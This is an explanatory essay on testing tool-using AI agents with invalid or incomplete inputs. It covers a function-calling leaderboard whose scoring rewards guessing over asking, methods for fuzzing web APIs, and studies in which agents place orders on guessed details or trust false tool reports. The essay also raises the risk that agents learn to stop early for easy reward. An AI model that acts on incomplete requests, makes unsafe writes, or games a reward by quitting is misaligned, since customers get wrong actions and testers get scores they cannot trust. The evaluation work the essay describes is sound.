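The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely cited test of tool use, includes requests that an agent can't or shouldn't act on. In its irrelevance category, as the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) explains, none of the available tools suits the request, and the agent should call none of them. This category exposes a weakness that valid requests would hide. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model that, after further training on clean tasks, failed 272 single-turn prompts it had previously passed. In half of these failures, it called an irrelevant tool instead of declining. Adding training examples in which a tool looked suitable but wasn't raised its score for declining from 75.0% to 89.6%, about its level before the training on clean tasks. Toucan's training data had a similar gap, and a similar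 remedy worked.

In two other categories, either the user leaves out a necessary detail or the test withholds a tool until later. The leaderboard's definition of both tasks says that the model should ask or point out the problem, but Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring program skips the turn on which it should do so. For example, if a user asks the model to buy shares without naming the company, the model can ask which company or guess one and place the order. Neither choice is scored on that turn, and the user's next message supplies the name in any case. If the model then asks for confirmation instead of placing the order, the scripted user doesn't reply and the model fails the whole conversation. The leaderboard's developers once had a check on the skipped turn but removed it after eight days.

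Each of these conversations also has a complete version, so Liu and Han could compare the two. They identified 223 pairs in which the missing item was needed for an action such as placing an order, and recorded whether each of seven models attempted such an action. On the incomplete requests, the models attempted one between 22% and 48% of the time, although in a few cases part of the request was still safe to carry out. GPT-5.4 was best at telling the versions apart, acting on 83.4% of the complete requests and refraining on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. But the official scoring ranked it sixth of the seven on the same incomplete conversations.

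Liu and Han then added one line to GPT-5.4's prompt, telling it to act directly and not ask. In the missing-detail category, the model attempted an action on 22.8% of incomplete requests, up from 11.4%, while its official score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. Most of the score gain came from later turns, where the model now continued instead of stopping. By contrast, telling Gemma 4 31B to ask before guessing made it better at deciding when to act but lowered its official score in three of the four multi-turn categories.

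## How invalid inputs can be scored and reported

The Berkeley leaderboard doesn't score the turn on which a model should ask for a missing detail. Agent testers can score such turns by adapting the methods developers routinely use to score how web APIs respond to invalid requests, although people who favour discarding invalid inputs might say that these inputs have no correct response.

### Valid and invalid requests to a web API

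A web API answers each request with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s mean that the request was faulty, and codes in the 500s mean that the server itself failed. Suppose a pet shop's API lets other programs add an animal to its stock list, and its schema requires an `id` and a `name`. A tester could send these two requests:

`{"id": 1, "name": "Rex", "tag": "dog"}`

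`{"id": 1, "tag": "dog"}`

The server should accept the valid request with a status code in the 200s and reject the request that lacks the required name with a code in the 400s. If it accepts the request without a name, it has accepted a record that violates its schema. If it responds to that request with a code in the 500s, the missing name has probably exposed a bug.

*Automated Black-Box Testing of Nominal and Error Scenarios in RESTful APIs*, by Corradini, Zampieri and colleagues, describes RestTestGen, a tool that generates valid and invalid requests from an API's schema. It first looks for valid requests that succeed. It then alters each one by removing a required field, changing a value's type or breaking a limit such as a maximum length. Because the original request worked, the alteration is the likely cause of any change in the response.

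The researchers tested two groups of real APIs. The figures for the second group are averages over ten rounds of testing.

| | 87 open APIs | 29 access-controlled APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Operations tested with valid requests | 2,560 | 388 |
| Operations that returned a server error | 151 | 14 |
| Operations whose replies broke the schema | 1,733 | 309 |
| Invalid requests sent | 1,285 | 608 |
| Invalid requests accepted | 864 (67%) | 46 (8%) |
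| Invalid requests that caused a server error | 23 (2%) | 7 (1%) |

A test with only valid requests would have missed everything in the last two rows. The counts can't show which track found more bugs, because they are of operations for valid requests and of individual requests for invalid ones. The 864 accepted requests probably include some false alarms too. RestTestGen tests a text field by putting a number in it, but in a web address a number is also valid text, so a server may be right to accept it. In other cases the schema may be stricter than the developers intended.

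The invalid requests were easier to score in one respect, because a server that rejected one had behaved correctly. When a server rejected a supposedly valid request, RestTestGen couldn't determine whether the server was wrong or the generator had chosen a bad value, so it set the result aside.

Schemathesis, another widely used tool, alters the schema instead of the request. It generates requests from variants of the schema that permit only data the original forbids. *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo, 2021) reports that with all its checks on, the tool found 755 defects in 14 of 16 services, 111 of them server errors. On openFEC, which publishes US election finance data, a run with default settings found 80 distinct server errors and a run with invalid requests found 73. On JupyterHub, which gives groups of users access to programming notebooks,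 the counts were 1 and 6. Some of the errors may be the same in both runs.

These bugs vary in importance. Sahin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation* that many server errors do little harm and reflect only incomplete input checks.

The *Checks* page in Schemathesis' current documentation lists separate checks for accepting valid data, rejecting invalid data and avoiding server errors. Developers need all three because a server that rejected every request would pass the check for rejecting invalid data. So would a server that crashed on every invalid request, since that check counts a server error as a rejection by default.

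### Rejection without side effects

A server can save part of an invalid request before rejecting it. For example, a request might change an order's address and set its quantity to "lots". The server could save the new address, then reject the request because of the quantity. Sahin and Arcuri (2026), in *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios*, test for this by reading the record, sending the faulty update and reading the record again to see whether it changed.

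Some fields, such as the current time, change by themselves, so a plain comparison would raise false alarms. Sahin and Arcuri therefore report a fault only if a value has disappeared or now matches what the rejected request tried to write.

Another of their checks sends the same valid update twice. Web software may automatically resend some kinds of update after a lost connection, on the assumption that repeating them is harmless. If a developer uses that kind of update to add a deposit to an account, a customer may occasionally receive the money twice. These two checks and seven others found 166 faults in 36 real APIs.

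### A minimum standard for agents

An agent doesn't return a status code, and several different replies to a broken record may be acceptable. The shop described earlier can still use a weak oracle, a set of rules that any acceptable response must follow. A weak oracle doesn't settle which response is best, so it avoids much of the oracle problem. Four rules would cover most of the dangerous behaviour described so far:

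| Rule | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No invented values | Trace each value the agent uses to the customer, a tool or the shop's policy | A false value that came from a tool |
| No unsafe write | Compare the database before and after the run | Harm outside the database, such as a wrong email |
| No endless retry | Count identical calls | Repeated calls with trivial changes |
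| An honest report | Compare the agent's reply with what it actually did | A vague reply that misleads without stating anything false |

Suppose the lookup for order 4471 breaks off at `"status": "deliv`, and again when the agent retries. One agent tells the customer that it can't confirm the order and passes the case to staff. Another asks the customer to try again in an hour. Both agents follow all four rules, though people may disagree about which gives better service. A third agent assumes that the order was delivered and issues a refund, which breaks the first two rules.

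The limit on retries is a matter of judgement. When Chen and colleagues trained agents to cope with faults, they gave no reward for a run with four or more identical calls. The shop might set a lower limit for refunds than for lookups. It could adopt Sahin and Arcuri's precaution about fields that change by themselves for the rule on writes.

An agent that apologised to every customer and did nothing else would follow all four rules, so the shop also has to score the agent on valid records, as API testers check that a server accepts valid requests. If a retry or another tool could have fixed a fault, the shop should record whether the agent finished the task.

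### Credit for stopping

Chen and colleagues left impossible tasks out of Bench2Robust's scored test because existing scoring programs often can't reward an agent for correctly giving up. They could have added their own reward for stopping, but feared it would teach agents to stop too early.

Giving credit for stopping is a serious risk in training, because an agent may learn that stopping is an easy way to earn a reward. In testing, designers can largely avoid this risk if they know which tasks are impossible, because they can give credit for stopping on those tasks and count it as a failure on the rest. With 100 tasks of each kind, an agent that always stops would score 100% on the impossible tasks and 0% on the solvable ones. An average of 50% would hide this difference, so designers need to report the two scores separately.

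### Whether the agent could have known

The rule against invented values doesn't cover an agent that repeats a false value from a tool. To judge that agent, a tester needs to know what other information it had seen. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare when contrary evidence reached the agent with when the agent first used the false information. They planted four kinds of silent fault in simulated retail and airline tasks and collected 1,191 runs from five models.

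In one kind of fault, an airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation, but the reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this by looking the reservation up again. In the main analysis of this fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. The agent never saw the unchanged reservation in 57 of those 101 runs, saw it before relying on the report in 17, and saw it only afterwards in 27.

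Those 17 runs were the only ones in which the agent went ahead despite evidence it had already seen. In the other 84, it trusted a tool that had reported success. For every case, He and colleagues had confirmed that an agent could have found the evidence in time, but whether it should have looked depends on its instructions. If the shop requires its agent to check each change before confirming it to a customer, the agent broke that rule in all 84 runs. Without such a requirement, trusting the tool seems reasonable.

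The timing also distinguishes models that would otherwise look the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false report in every run, but DeepSeek never saw the unchanged reservation, while GPT-5.6 Terra usually saw it too late. A developer might fix the second problem by telling the agent to check the reservation before it replies.

The tools' design also affects how often agents rely on the false report. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which agents did so rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

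A score based only on how a run ends would produce different results. The agent no longer endorsed the false report at the end of 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, but it still endorsed the report at the end of 14 of the 17 where the evidence came early. He and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether an agent avoided the error and whether it later changed its position. Neither measure shows whether the agent undid any harm, and determining that requires checking the stored data.

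People can judge consistently whether an agent relied on false data. Three reviewers independently examined 120 runs and agreed almost perfectly, and a fourth settled the disagreements. Automated methods did worse. A schema validator found none of the cases, as expected, because the data was well formed. Two of the better methods, a language-model judge and an adapted tool for diagnosing agent failures, each found just over 80% of the cases. But among runs in which the agent received false data without relying on it, the judge raised false alarms on 16 of 20 and the diagnostic tool on 16 of 30. These methods seem to detect the presence of a fault more reliably than the agent's response to it.

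### A procedure for reporting discards

If testers can score invalid inputs, they don't need to delete them. The shop could follow these steps:

1. Label each input that fails a check, and keep the original even if the pipeline repairs or rewrites it.
2. Log which check the input failed, the reason and the version of the filter.
3. Publish how many inputs the generator produced, how many passed and how many failed for each reason.
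4. Run the agent on both groups and report the scores separately.
5. Use deployment records to weight each group by how often such inputs arrive in use.

Sahin and colleagues offer a model for the second step. Their project gives each type of web-API fault a fixed code so that different testing tools can report results in the same format. It reserves codes 900 to 999 for experimental checks. Four of the most popular tools, which together use 52 kinds of check, have joined the project. Agent testers could begin with a code for each of the five grounds for deletion described at the start and add more specific codes as needed.

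Suppose 60 of the shop's 150 discarded inputs lack an order status and the other 90 give the price in words. The shop's report might then look like this, with invented failure counts and deployment shares.

| Group | Responses | Failures | Share of responses in use | Contribution to the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the schema check | 850 | 43 (5.1%) | 98% | 4.96 points |
| No order status | 60 | 24 (40%) | 1.8% | 0.72 points |
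| Price in words | 90 | 6 (6.7%) | 0.2% | 0.01 points |

The estimated failure rate in use is 5.7%, and the filter would hide about 13% of failures. If the shop had pooled its 1,000 responses, it would have reported 7.3%, because the generator makes far more malformed records than the real database does. If it had treated all 150 discards as one group with a 20% failure rate, instead of weighting them by reason, it would have estimated 5.4%, because the more harmful fault is rarer among the discards than among the malformed records in use.

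The combined failure rate mixes two standards. The shop can compare the agent's handling of a valid record with the correct outcome, but for an invalid record it may check only the four minimum rules. An agent can follow those rules and still give poor service, so the combined rate may be too low. The rate also leaves out any real fault that the generator never produces.

### Auditing a sample of old discards

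A developer who has already deleted thousands of inputs from a test, but kept a copy, doesn't have to review them all. Suppose a shop has 5,000 discards. It draws 200 at random and asks a reviewer who knows the live system whether each could plausibly occur in use. The reviewer judges 30 of them realistic, which is 15%. An approximate 95% interval for the share among all 5,000 is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200),

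or roughly 10% to 20%. The filter has therefore probably removed between 500 and 1,000 realistic inputs, with a best estimate of 750.

The 15% does not estimate q, the share of inputs in use that the filter would delete, because a reviewer can recognize a plausible timeout message without knowing whether the shop receives one a day or one a year.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewer recognizes every realistic input but wrongly accepts 5% of the unrealistic ones, the true share is about 10.5% rather than 15%. A second reviewer would help reveal such errors. A random sample can also miss rare faults. If only 50 of the 5,000 discards involve expired credentials, about two will appear among the 200, so the shop should sample separately for each logged reason.

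Next, the shop runs the agent on the 30 realistic inputs. If it breaks the minimum rules on 9 of them, its failure rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 48%. This estimate is enough to show that the filter has been hiding a problem, but it is too imprecise to compare two agents. To compare them, the shop would have to review more discarded inputs or write new tests based on the realistic ones.

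If none of the 200 inputs were realistic, the shop could be about 95% confident that fewer than 75 of the 5,000 (1.5%) were. It would then have a good reason to keep the filter.

### Costs

The main demand is on reviewers' time. At three minutes each, reviewing 200 discards takes ten hours, or twenty with a second reviewer. Halving the width of the interval would require four times as many discards. Reviewers also need to know the live system well, and people with that knowledge usually have other work.

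False alarms add to the work. Meta's engineers still had about four false alarms for every real bug after automatic screening. The rule against invented values may flag a correct total that the agent calculated from two prices. Tests with valid inputs also produce false alarms. According to the Schemathesis documentation, an API may reject generated data that fits its schema if the schema leaves out some of the API's rules.

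One fault can also produce many reports. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo describe a tool that reported more than a thousand "not found" responses to web addresses it had made up at random. They counted these as a single defect. The shop should count distinct faults as well as failed inputs, or one bad error message could dominate its results.

Scores also become harder to compare. The weights come from each shop's own records, so two shops could test the same agent on the same inputs and publish different overall rates. A new generator would also change the mix of discards, even if the agent stayed the same. Sahin and colleagues describe a similar problem with tools that test web APIs. Each tool reports faults in its own way, so researchers usually compare tools only on server errors and ignore other faults. The shop can reduce the problem by continuing to publish its score on a fixed set of valid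 inputs, so it can still compare this year's agent with last year's.
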